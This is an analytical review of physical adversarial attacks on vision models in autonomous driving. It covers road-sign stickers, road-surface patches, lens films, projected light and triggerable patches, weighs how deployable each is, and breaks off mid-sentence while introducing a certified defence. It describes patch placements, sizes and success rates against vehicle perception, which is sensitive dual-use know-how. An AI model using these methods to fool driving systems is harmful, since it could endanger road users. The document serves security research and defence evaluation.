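# When an adversarial attack can be deployed in the real world: limits on region, patch size, queries and physical conditions

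## What adversarial attacks are and what the physical world rules out

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Researchers have built them against speech recognisers, text models and malware detectors, but mostly against models that interpret images. Attacking an image model through a camera is harder than giving it an altered file. Printing, changing light, distance and the lens can all alter the pattern before it reaches the model, so a pattern that works every time as an image file may have no effect outdoors.

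The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of the model's originally correct predictions that the attack makes wrong. That number means little without knowing what the experiment allowed the attacker to do. An attacker who can change every pixel and read the model's inner workings will nearly always succeed, but an attacker standing beside a road does not have that access.

### The digital attack and what it assumes

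The simplest target is an image classifier, a model that takes a whole picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a confidence for each label on the list. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the field's standard example. GoogLeNet, a classifier for everyday objects and animals, correctly labels a photograph of a panda, but labels it a gibbon once a pattern too faint for people to notice is added. The pattern changes each colour value by 0.007 on the network's own scale, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can store.

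Most later work states the task in the same way. Write x for the image, y for its correct label and f for the classifier. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

The max norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single colour value, so ε caps the change to each value separately. With ε = 8/255, each red, green and blue value may move by at most eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An attacker who can compute the model's gradient needs to do so only once to find a candidate δ. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each colour value raises the model's error, and the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues moves every value by the full ε in that direction.

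A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, shows why such small changes are enough. With n inputs and weights of average size m, changing every input by ε in the right direction shifts the sum by εmn. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large shift. A sticker that covers a hundredth of the picture changes only a hundredth of the inputs, so each would have to change a hundred times as much to produce the same shift. If the original change was 8/255, that is more than the whole range from black to white. This is a rule of thumb, since real networks are not linear and some pixels matter more than others, but it helps explain why printable attacks are usually visible.

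The formula makes three assumptions: the attacker may change every pixel, including the background; the exact numbers x + δ reach the model without passing through a printer or lens; and the view is fixed, since δ is made for one picture from one position in one light. Shao (2023), in *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch*, doubts that tampering with the model's input directly is practical, because well-designed software is hard to break into and an intruder who succeeds may no longer need to trick the model. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) recounts that early adversarial images kept their effect when researchers printed and re-photographed them, so an attacker doesn't need access to the model's data. But the researchers printed the entire altered picture, which is of little use to someone who wants to tamper with a real stop sign.

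Researchers knew that the exercise was artificial. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls it a "toy game", worth playing because it is clear and because defenders find it so hard to win. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) is more critical. It found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences, but could not find one real product or service where an attacker would need a change that no human could detect. In its best-known example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no expertise and works in any light. It is therefore fair to ask of every road-sign attack what the pattern offers that vandalism does not. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that the attacker may be able to deny intent and that the attack may go unnoticed for longer.

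### Classifiers, detectors and the attacker's goal

A classifier has to choose one label for the whole picture, so an attacker can change that label by adding something more striking than anything else in the frame. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a table with a banana on it, which the classifier VGG16 labelled "banana" with 97% confidence. When they laid a printed sticker on the table, clear of the banana, VGG16 answered "toaster" with 99% confidence. The sticker was an adversarial patch, a change confined to one or more small areas and usually visible and printable.

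Unlike a classifier, an object detector takes a scene and returns a set of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. A sticker that produces a false toaster in one corner therefore need not affect the detection of a banana in another, and Brown and colleagues expected this of theirs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, rates detectors as harder targets in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, because the attacker has to defeat the classification in many boxes of different sizes. This matters for road signs because a moving car has to locate a sign before classifying it. In the most influential road-sign experiment, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers and cropped the sign out of each image by hand.

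An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong answer counts as success, or targeted, where the model must give the answer the attacker chose, such as classifying a stop sign as a 45 mph limit. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) formulates the targeted attack as choosing a label t and minimising the model's error for t, within the same cap ε and with every pixel in its valid range.

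Attacks on object detectors can have two further goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss an object that is there, and an appearing attack makes it report one that isn't. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) developed methods for both. According to *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a hiding attack has to remove the features that mark an object as a traffic sign, while an attack that makes the detector mistake one sign for another has to keep those features and destroy only the ones that belong to the correct class. Some benchmarks don't separate hiding from misclassification. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a test set of 14,651 real road signs onto which software renders patches, counts an attack as successful if the detector either misses the sign or gives it the wrong class.

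For an appearing attack, people must also not see the object as the thing the model reports. Without this condition, a real stop sign would count as an attack, because it also makes a detector report a stop sign. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested this in a user study. 21% of participants took the paper's own pattern for a normal sign, whereas 68% identified a rival pattern containing the word "STOP" as a stop sign. The rival pattern is closer to a forged sign than to an adversarial example.

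### What the attacker can see of the model

White-box access means that the attacker knows the model's parameters and can compute gradients. The manufacturer's staff have it, a tester under contract may have it, and everyone has it when a product runs on a published model. Otherwise, an outsider would have to extract the model from the device. Eykholt and colleagues defended their white-box assumption partly by arguing that an attacker could reverse-engineer a vehicle and closely approximate its model, but they had built both classifiers in their road-sign tests themselves. NIST gives a more modest reason for studying white-box attacks, which is to learn how a system performs against the worst possible adversary.

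Other attackers can only query the model, sending one input and reading back one output each time. Under score access, the attacker sees the output confidences and can tell that a small change has helped even when the label stays the same. Under hard-label access, the attacker sees only the final decision, so most small changes seem to have no effect. Cloud services that rent out models return labels or confidences to any customer, and Wei, Pu and colleagues (2022) note in *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* that many face-recognition systems run on commercial interfaces open to queries. Cars reveal less. If a car's dashboard displays the speed limit it has read, the owner has something like hard-label access, but each query requires a drive past a sign.

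An attacker who cannot query the target at all can only use a transfer attack, which means building the pattern on a substitute model, the surrogate, and hoping that it works on the target. Anyone with a suitable computer can try this, and Wei, Pu and colleagues describe it as the usual approach against vehicle detectors, where query access is often unavailable. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimised patches on two detectors and found that they substantially degraded others not used in the optimisation. Patches usually lose some strength when transferred. In one of the *REAP* tests, a patch computed on the target detector succeeded on 17.7% of signs, compared with 13.5% for one computed on a different detector. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker had some effect on a phone app they had never studied, but only when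 the sticker filled a significant part of the picture.

Headline results are hard to interpret without this information. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tabulates earlier attacks by the access they assume. One of them, DPatch, cut a detector's mean average precision (the standard accuracy score) from 65.7% to zero with a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, but it had white-box access and existed only in image files. Of the nine attacks on traffic-sign recognition that Wei, Pu and colleagues list, five are white-box, and the other four all date from 2021 or later.

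A paper can state an attacker's powers in a few conditions that readers can check against a real street. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) studies driving systems that describe a scene in words and recommend an action. Its attacker can submit images and read the answers, has no access to the car's sensors or software, and can put patches only on roadside advertising such as billboards and bus shelters.

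### From computed pattern to captured image

A digital attack changes the pixels after the camera has taken the picture, and a physical attack changes the world before it does. Eykholt and colleagues named four obstacles that follow from the move:

- **Distance and angle.** An approaching car photographs the sign from a continuously changing position, and the pattern has to keep working throughout. Light, weather and dirt vary as well.
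- **Background.** Digital methods spread their changes over the whole image. Someone tampering with a sign has no control over the trees and buildings behind it, and these shift with the viewpoint. The usual remedy is a mask, a map that marks with 1 the pixels an attack may change and with 0 those it may not.
- **Faintness.** A change as small as the one in the panda picture may never register on a camera's sensor, so the hardware sets a lower limit on how subtle an attack can be.
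- **Colour.** A computed pattern can contain colours that no printer can produce, and even printable colours come out slightly wrong.

Their own algorithm, RP2, builds all four into the search for a pattern.

*Physical Adversarial Attack Meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) divides a physical attack into four steps. The attacker generates a pattern on a computer, then manufactures an object that carries it, such as a sticker, a T-shirt or a pair of spectacle frames. A camera captures the object in its surroundings, and the resulting image goes into the model, where the attack succeeds or fails. Manufacture introduces colour errors. Distance, angle, background and faintness affect capture, the step the attacker controls least. The attacker usually cannot adjust the pattern afterwards. In the deployment model that *AdvScene* (2026) treats as common, the attacker optimises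 a patch once and attaches it, and the patch then stays the same while viewpoint and distance change.

### One image, one class or any scene

The panda pattern is made for a single photograph. A per-image attack like this suits a file the attacker has in advance, but a moving car's camera never takes the same picture twice, and the attacker does not see the picture before the model processes it. A per-class patch is meant to work on every object of one kind, such as any stop sign, and a universal patch is meant to work in any scene. Reviewers disagree on how to classify the road-sign stickers. *Towards robust sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) classifies them as working on any stop sign, while Shao regards them as tailored to a specific target.

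Hingun and colleagues made per-class patches from a few photographs of each sign type and tested them on other photographs. They consider these patches a more realistic and more alarming threat than patches computed for each individual sign, since one printed design could be used on millions of signs. Per-class patches are also less effective. Against a detector hardened by training on attacks, a 10-by-10-inch patch succeeded on 16.0% of signs when computed for each sign, and on 5.1% when one patch had to work for the whole class. For a second hardened detector, the figures were 28.2% and 17.7%. A success rate measured with individually computed patches can thus be three times what a printed sticker would achieve under otherwise equal conditions.

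For the universal patch, Brown and colleagues changed the objective itself. They looked for the patch p that maximises

E[log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t))],

where ŷ is the label the attacker wants and A pastes the patch into image x at location l after a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of scale. E is the average over many random images, locations and transformations. Averaging over simulated views in this way goes by the name of expectation over transformation (EOT). Since no particular background enters the result, the attacker needs no knowledge of the scene, and strangers can download the finished patch and print it. The price is size. Changing one pixel in a thousand can be enough for an untargeted white-box attack on one small image, and a patch that has to produce a chosen label in any scene on an unfamiliar model must be far larger.

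Per-class and universal patches are therefore the types to look for in a report of a deployable attack. Five questions remain about them, and a clear failure on any one is enough to rule out using the attack outside the laboratory.

1. Where may the change go?
2. How large must it be?
3. Does it survive printing, distance and light?
4. How many queries does it take to build?
5. Does an error by the model change what the whole system does?

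## Where the change may go: a sign, a road surface or a camera lens

Adding a mask to the formula for a digital attack takes one symbol. The altered picture becomes

x′ = x + M·δ,

where M is the mask of ones and zeros and the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where M is 0 the model receives the original pixel, whatever δ contains there. The usual search methods carry over. *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) restricts the gradient to the masked area and then applies the fast gradient sign method and its relatives as before.

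For a tampered road sign, the mask M rules out any change to the sky, the pole and the car in front. It doesn't limit how strong the change is inside the region. It also doesn't account for whether anyone could physically reach the region, so a mask around a cloud is as mathematically valid as one around a stop sign.

### A small example

In a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with a square sign of 20 by 20 pixels in the middle, an attacker might be allowed to change the whole picture, only the sign, or only a strip one pixel wide around the sign's edge. If an attacker who can change the whole picture must shift every colour value by at least 8 steps (out of 255), then by the rule of thumb for linear models, an attacker who can change fewer values must shift each one proportionally more to get the same effect.

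| Region open to change | Pixels | Share of picture | Colour values | Change needed per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1,024 | 100% | 3,072 | 8 steps |
| Sign only | 400 | 39% | 1,200 | about 20 steps |
| Strip at the sign's edge | 76 | 7% | 228 | about 108 steps |

A change of 20 steps might pass for dirt or fading, but a change of 108 steps is easy to see and often impossible to make. For example, a white border is already at the maximum value of 255, so the attacker cannot brighten it. A strip that covers something the model relies on may still work much better than the table suggests.

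The camera in the example is also stationary. From a moving car, the sign grows and drifts across the frame, so the attacker must recalculate the mask's position in each frame, even though the mask stays in the same place on the sign.

### Covering, tinting and adding light

Adding δ to a pixel makes sense in an image file, but a sticker hides what is underneath it. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, therefore replace the masked pixels:

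x′ = (1 − M)·x + M·δ.

*Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), a paper on defences, contrasts replacing pixels with the traditional method of adding noise δ to them. For a single picture, both methods can produce the same result, because the attacker can choose δ to make up the difference. They differ when one pattern has to work on many pictures, because a sticker covers a clean sign and a muddy one with the same ink.

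Translucent film lies in between. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2020) models it as x′ = (1 − α)·x + α·γ, where γ is the film's colour and α is its opacity, from 0 for clear to 1 for solid. Projected light comes closest to the additive formula, but a lamp can only brighten a surface.

### The surfaces compared

| Surface | What it demands | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
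| Stickers on the sign | Access to the sign; a pattern that works from a small area | Drivers, pedestrians, maintenance crews |
| Poster over the whole sign | A full-size print that still passes for the real sign | The same people, with more altered surface to look at |
| Patch elsewhere in the scene | A free spot in the camera's view, usually close to the target if the model is a detector | Passers-by see an odd picture, though the sign is untouched |
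| Patch on the road | A large printed area and time on the carriageway | Drivers and the road authority |
| Film on the camera lens | Hands on the vehicle | The owner or a mechanic; nobody at the roadside |
| Projected light | Equipment near the scene and dim surroundings | Anyone present while the lamp is on; no trace afterwards |

A poster lets the attacker change the whole face of the sign. Zolfi and colleagues cite one such attack, in which a newly printed stop sign with patterns in its background evaded detection by Faster R-CNN. A drawback of both stickers and posters is that they stay in public view on an object meant to attract attention.

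Putting the patch somewhere other than the sign would avoid much of that attention. Brown and colleagues' toaster sticker worked this way, but Karmon and colleagues report that it had to cover about 10% of the picture to succeed in about 90% of conditions. Their own attack worked with a patch covering about 2%, a square of 42 by 42 pixels in a picture of 299 by 299, placed in a corner away from the main object. They had white-box access to their target, Inception v3, a classifier of everyday objects. When they optimised the square for one picture and one position, moving it by a single pixel restored the original label with high confidence.

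Karmon and colleagues then trained patches on a hundred pictures, at random positions. When limited to valid colour values, these patches made the classifier drop the correct label in 78.9% of attempts on new pictures and choose the attacker's label in 74.1%. They were looking for classifiers' blind spots and worked only with image files, so the 2% figure doesn't show how large a physical sticker would need to be to work.

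Remote placement is even harder against detectors. In *TPatch*, Zhu, Ji and colleagues (2023) explain that a patch's position largely determines which part of a detector's output it can affect. To hide a stop sign, they attach the patch to the sign. They use a free-standing board only to make the detector detect an object that isn't there, and the false object appears where the board is. A patch that fools a classifier from the corner of the frame is therefore weak evidence that a car's detector could be fooled the same way.

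### A patch on the road

A road surface gives an attacker far more area than a sign. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) used the road surface to attack automated lane centring, the driver-assistance function that steers a car along the middle of its lane. They targeted OpenPilot, open-source software that owners can install in more than 80 car models, and had full knowledge of its lane-detection network. They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, their figure for a driver's average reaction time. To leave its lane, the car had to move sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road.

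The patch is a rectangle 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long, with a pattern that imitates stains on repaired asphalt. The pattern uses only shades of grey, is darker than the lane markings, and reproduces any markings the patch covers. Half of its pixels keep the plain asphalt colour.

Fooling the network on one frame moves the car by at most 0.3 millimetres at 45 mph, because the car limits how fast the steering can turn. The pattern therefore has to work on many consecutive frames, and each small deviation changes the next camera image. Sato and colleagues simulated this process using a recorded drive. They converted each frame to a view from above, added the patch, computed the steering response, moved the simulated car and generated the next frame from its new position. They then optimised the pattern to bend the driving path that the software derives from the detected lane lines.

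Sato and colleagues tested the patches on 40 recorded clips, attacking each once to the left and once to the right. The patches succeeded in at least 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average. Much of this success came from simulating the car's own movement. With a 36-metre patch, the attack that used this simulation succeeded in 100% of scenarios, while one optimised with EOT on single frames succeeded in only 50%. With a 12-metre patch, the success rates were 66% and 0%.

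The attack was tested physically in separate parts, and no test put a full-size patch in front of a moving car. A printed road and patch at one-twelfth scale, filmed with OpenPilot's own camera device, produced a steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 23.4° predicted in simulation. A real Toyota hit cardboard obstacles in all ten trials, but the researchers injected the attack's effect into the software instead of placing a patch on the road.

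Laying 36 metres of material at once would be conspicuous, so Sato and colleagues also divided the area into 15 pieces, each 1.8 by 7.2 metres, and asked how many an attacker could leave out.

| Pieces laid | Success rate | Average time to success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (whole area) | 100% | 0.89 s |
| 12 | 98.8% | 0.94 s |
| 8 | 93.8% | 1.28 s |
| 6 | 76.3% | 1.63 s |

Two people would need five to ten seconds to lay each piece of the patch, according to an estimate based on videos of adhesive road patches. Nobody timed an actual attempt. Eight pieces add up to about 104 square metres of printed material.

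In a survey of 100 people with driving experience, fewer than 25% said they would take over the steering before the patch took effect, even with the most visible pattern. With the two fainter patterns, the figure was below 15% at 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane, close to the figure for a clean repair patch. The participants judged still pictures with the patch edited in, and only people who would have left the system on in the unaltered scene could take part. The survey did not test whether a road authority would leave an unexplained repair in place.

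### A film on the lens, and projected light

An attacker who puts a sticker on the camera lens needs no access to the sign or the road, and the sticker travels with the car. It stays in the same part of the image while the signs move, so one pattern has to work on stop signs wherever they appear. Zolfi and colleagues built their pattern from eight blurred ovals on transparent film, because nobody can align a pattern on a lens to the exact pixel. They optimised it to lower the detector's confidence in stop signs, disrupt the placement of their bounding boxes, keep other objects detectable and use printable colours.

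They printed the film at about 15 by 8 millimetres, put it on a webcam and pointed the webcam at a screen showing driving videos.

| Film on the lens | Stop signs missed | Other objects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised ovals | 42.27% | 21.54% |
| Random ovals | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Plain red | 93.3% | 82.7% |

Random ovals, which require no knowledge of the model, account for nearly half of the effect on stop signs. Optimisation made the attack more selective, doubling the missed stop signs while barely affecting the detection of other objects. A plain red film hides far more signs, but it also hides most other objects, so the driver or the car's self-checks would have a good chance of noticing. In most scenes the detector eventually found the stop sign, but too late to leave the car much time to brake.

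Zolfi and colleagues also placed single-colour films on the front camera of a Tesla Model X. A red film hid a stop sign, and a cyan one made the car display a red traffic light as green. These films did not carry the optimised pattern, so the results show that the lens is a weak point but provide little evidence about the oval design.

The main obstacle to putting a film on the lens is physical access to the camera. Zolfi and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the lens, for instance through the supply chain, but someone with that access could simply cover the camera. *Adversarial Camera Patch* (2023) makes the same assumption but, unlike the earlier attack, doesn't need white-box access to the model. It describes its film by only position, colour, width and transparency, and its physical tests used only three colours (pink, blue and green).

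Projectors and lasers work from a distance and leave nothing behind. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, object that the equipment is expensive, that the attacks depend heavily on the surrounding light, and that defences which look for optical irregularities weaken them considerably. The attacker, or a device they have left, also has to be there when the car passes.

### How an attacker chooses the spot

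The simplest way to choose the region is by hand. Karmon and colleagues used the corners of the picture because the main object was least likely to be there. Sato and colleagues marked their rectangle on the view from above, following the width and shape of the lane. Within the rectangle, each round of the optimisation kept the cells where the pattern differed most from plain asphalt, on the assumption that these contributed most to the attack.

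A saliency map gives a more systematic starting point. It marks the pixels to which the model's output is most sensitive, which on a road sign tend to be the digits, letters or arrows. However, a low value on the map does not prove that a region is safe. Karmon and colleagues computed which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label after their own patches had caused an error, and in some pictures those pixels lay mostly outside the patch.

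The third option is to search for position and pattern together. Pixel coordinates are whole numbers, so a gradient method can't optimise them directly. Zolfi and colleagues instead described the centre of each oval on the film by continuous coordinates, which they optimised along with its size, slant and colour. Ji and colleagues mention attacks that keep an ordinary sticker's design fixed and search only for its position and rotation. GRAPHITE, an attack that uses only the model's final decision, automates the choice of mask. Joint searches tend to find better spots than a person would, but if the result depends on an exact position, whoever puts the sticker up must place it exactly.

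### The rim of the sign

In December 2025, Ji and colleagues put their attack on the rim of a speed limit sign because drivers pay less attention to it. Patches that cover the digits attack what the model relies on, but drivers look there too. The rim's shape and size also follow national standards, so an attacker could make one ring design for every sign of a type and position it easily.

The mask was a ring made from the sign's outermost contour, which was found with the Segment Anything Model, a general tool for outlining objects in pictures. The ring's width was 4% of the picture's shorter side, and it covered less than 10% of the pixels on average. A second network then filled the ring with a pattern and was penalised for colours and textures that differed from the sign's. A wider ring fooled the models more often but began to cover the sign's content.

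The tests used four classifiers and 265 pictures of signs from 53 classes. With white-box access, the best success rates in image files were 92.0% on MobileNetV3, 89.2% on ResNet18, 84.1% on GTSRB-CNN and 80.1% on ResNet50. Patterns made on one model worked on another in up to 74.0% of cases, but patterns made on the other three models transferred poorly to GTSRB-CNN.

For the physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. The patterns came from GTSRB-CNN and succeeded in 78.3% of cases on that model and in 43.3% to 51.7% on the other three models. The success rate fell with distance but changed little with angle.

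These distances are short even after allowing for scale. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so a printed sign that filled it would look about as large from 1.5 metres as a 60-centimetre sign does from a little over 4 metres, when a car has almost passed it. The researchers also cropped each photograph to the sign before classifying it, so the test left out the detection step. They did not try the ring on a metal sign.

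The claim that drivers would overlook the ring has even less support, because the study had no human participants and relied on numerical measures of similarity between pictures. On one of these, structural similarity, the conspicuous square patch of Brown and colleagues scored higher (0.959) than the ring (0.929), so the measure is a poor guide to what a driver notices. The idea of using the rim is plausible, but a viewing test with real drivers is needed to settle whether they would overlook it.

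### One car or every car

A fixed sticker affects every vehicle that passes. Zhu and colleagues regard this as a weakness for the attacker, since a test car equipped to detect such patches could find the sticker before the intended victim arrives. Investigators would also know where to look if errors kept occurring at one junction. A film on the camera lens avoids the problem because it affects only one car.

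Zhu and colleagues optimised a patch to work only when ultrasound blurs the camera's image. Some cameras use motion sensors to steady the picture, and ultrasound at the right frequency can disturb those sensors and cause the blur. In road tests with a small autonomous vehicle, the patch hid a stop sign in all frames of a 150-frame run, while the same kind of blur without a patch did so in only 3.3%. Ordinary driving triggered the patch in roughly 1% of frames. All these road figures come from the best run of 150 frames in each video, so they overstate how well the attack works, and the vehicle never exceeded 15 km/h.

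To use the trigger, the attacker also needs a camera of the same model as the victim's, knowledge of its sensors, and a sound source on the car, in a following vehicle or at the roadside within about six metres. The tests used smartphones with image stabilisation, which the sound disturbs, so the trigger would not work on a car camera without it.

*SwitchPatch* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the sound with a visible trigger, such as coloured light on the patch or a traffic cone beside it. The attacker no longer needs to know the camera, and a cheap torch with colour filters is enough. The result is less dependable. In physical tests on three detectors, between 37% and 49% of attempts met all three conditions: the patch did nothing in normal light, hid the sign under one colour and changed its label under another. Hiding alone succeeded in over 96% of cases. Daylight weakens the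 effect of the coloured light, and the cone had no effect beyond about 30 centimetres from the sign.

Visible triggers also let the attacker choose when to attack but not which vehicles to affect, since every car that passes while the light is on encounters the same altered sign. Someone has to switch on the lamp or set out the cone, so the attacker loses the main practical advantage of a sticker, which can work when whoever placed it is far away.

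## How large the patch must be

Researchers give the size of a patch as a share of the picture, as a share of the object that carries it, in inches or centimetres, or in pixels at the camera. These figures can differ greatly for the same sticker. A 10-inch square covers 9% of a common stop sign, but about 0.02% of the picture from a car's camera ten metres away.

### Converting between measures of size

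A stop sign is a regular octagon, so its area is 2(√2 − 1)w², where w is the distance between opposite sides. A 36-inch sign has an area of about 1,074 square inches. A patch of 10 by 10 inches covers 9% of it, and two patches of 10 by 20 inches cover 37%. American stop signs also come in 24-inch and 48-inch sizes, and the 10-inch square would cover 21% of the smaller sign and 5% of the larger one.

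The width of the patch at the camera depends on distance:

width in pixels = f · W / Z,

where f is the camera's focal length in pixels, W is the real width and Z is the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 10-inch patch facing the camera is about 25 pixels wide at 10 metres and 8 pixels wide at 30 metres. Any finer detail in the print is lost before the picture reaches the model.

The table applies these formulas to a 36-inch stop sign and a frame of 2,048 by 1,536 pixels.

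| Patch | Share of the sign | Share of a square crop around the sign | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 30 m | Share of the frame at 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 9% | 8% | 25 × 25 | 8 × 8 | 0.02% |
| 10 × 20 in | 19% | 15% | 25 × 51 | 8 × 17 | 0.04% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 37% | 31% | 25 × 51 each | 8 × 17 each | 0.08% |

The physical size of a patch covering "2% of the image" depends on how much of the scene the image shows, and overlooking this is the most common misreading of the phrase. Sign classifiers usually receive a picture cropped to the sign, so 2% is a square about 5 inches wide. A detector receives the whole frame, where 2% would be a square 250 pixels wide, equivalent to a board 2.5 metres across at a distance of 10 metres.

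A patch's share of the image width is also easy to confuse with its share of the area. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested printed patches indoors on two versions of the YOLO detector. They describe one patch, which can lie anywhere in the scene, as 10% to 30% of the image width. In their 720p video, a square patch 30% as wide as the image would fill 16% of the picture. Larger patches suppressed more detections, and the effect was stronger when software inserted the patch than when the camera filmed a print.

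Their other patch had to overlap its target, and they tested squares from 4 to 16 centimetres wide. The smallest patch that clearly lowered the detector's confidence was 11 centimetres wide for a tennis racket and 7 centimetres for the other objects, such as a cup and a bottle. A patch's width is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the target.

### REAP: patches measured in inches on real signs

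Hingun and colleagues released the REAP benchmark in 2022 and expanded it in 2023. They were dissatisfied with both usual kinds of test because researchers who print patches can photograph only a few objects, and those who work with image files often paste a square at a random position, at full brightness and facing the camera. REAP keeps the scale of a digital test but fits each patch to a sign in one of 8,433 street photographs taken around the world.

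The photographs don't show how large each sign is, so Hingun and colleagues assigned each type of sign a standard size from the US rules for expressways. They could then specify patches in inches, although some of the signs will be larger or smaller than the standard.

To place a patch, the software finds the sign's outline, fits a polygon or an ellipse to it and derives four reference points. These determine how to tilt and scale the patch to match the sign (a triangle offers only three points, which allows a simpler correction). The software then adjusts the light by replacing the patch P with

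αP + β,

where β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values and α is the gap between the 20th and the 80th. A patch on a sign in deep shade thus becomes dark and loses contrast.

To check how realistic this procedure is, Hingun and colleagues photographed 11 signs in four settings, each with and without a printed patch. They then rendered the patch onto each of the 44 clean photographs and compared the result with the photograph of the real patch. The average error in the position of the patch's corners was 1.13 with full perspective correction and 1.72 when the software only moved and scaled the patch. The colours were off by about 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both measures compare pictures, so they do not establish that a detector reacts to a rendered patch exactly as it would to a printed one.

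The main tests used one patch per sign class, each made from five photographs with white-box access to the detector. The targets were Faster R-CNN, YOLOF and DINO, each in a plain version and one trained on attacks to resist them (adversarial training). The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Hardened Faster R-CNN | Hardened YOLOF | Hardened DINO |
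|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 in | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 in | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

A 10-inch square patch raised the plain detectors' miss rates by 11 to 18 percentage points. Only the largest patch option made them miss at least half of the signs. According to Hingun and colleagues, the sticker attack of Eykholt and colleagues used patches of about that size, which would explain its high success rate.

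Attacks on the street could do better or worse than these figures. An attacker without white-box access would usually do worse, but a better method than the two existing ones tested might do more with the same area.

The results for detectors hardened by adversarial training need more caution. Hingun and colleagues conclude that this training stops the attacks almost completely, yet the hardened YOLOF missed 57.7% of signs with the largest patches. The hardened DINO, oddly, did better with a patch on the sign than without one, and the researchers suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches it saw in training. Neither individually computed patches nor patches transferred from other models broke the hardened DINO, but the researchers still call their conclusion tentative and ask for further work.

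#### The gap between synthetic and realistic tests

Hingun and colleagues also ran a synthetic test of the kind common in earlier work. They rotated one clean drawing of each sign type by up to 15 degrees and placed it on street backgrounds. For this comparison, they grouped the real signs into 11 classes by shape and size. The table shows attack success rates on the plain detectors, with the synthetic figure before the realistic one.

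| Patch | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 in | 73.1% / 39.2% | 88.6% / 38.9% | 56.9% / 28.0% |
| 10 × 20 in | 88.3% / 56.1% | 91.1% / 52.8% | 72.6% / 38.4% |
| Two of 10 × 20 in | 99.6% / 82.0% | 100.0% / 86.1% | 96.4% / 83.5% |

For these detectors, the synthetic test exaggerates attack success most for small and medium-sized patches, which an attacker who wants to avoid attention would prefer. The gap was widest for the hardened YOLOF, where a 10-inch square patch succeeded on 73.4% of synthetic signs and 12.7% of real ones. Readers can't estimate real-world success by simply scaling down the synthetic results, because the sign types that were easiest to attack in one test were often not the easiest in the other.

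Lighting accounts for much of the difference. When Hingun and colleagues left out the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 percentage points on YOLOF and 14 on Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the perspective correction had less effect. The unadjusted patch probably succeeds more often because it has more contrast. It keeps the full range from black to white, while the sign around it has the narrower range of an outdoor photograph.

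A more recent test suggests that a small area can be enough against a weaker target. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) placed plain black or white stickers on Street View pictures of road signs. One or two stickers made the classifier LISA-CNN give wrong labels with up to 90% confidence, and the same coordinates worked on every sign tested. This result does not contradict the low success rates of small patches in REAP, because LISA-CNN is a classifier, not a detector.

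### Why provable defences depend on size

Adversarial training offers no guarantee against an attack that nobody has tried. A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size, whatever its pattern and position, can change the model's answer on a given picture. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the defence gives the correct label and the proof holds. The remaining pictures are not necessarily vulnerable, since the proof can fail even where no attack works.

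Early certified defences such as PatchGuard limited each of the network's internal features to a small part of the picture, so that a small patch could corrupt only a few of them. This also left the network with less context. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, the best version of PatchGuard labelled only about 55% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2% of the picture was 26.0%.

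Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, took a different route that works with any image classifier. It hides parts of the picture and compares the answers:

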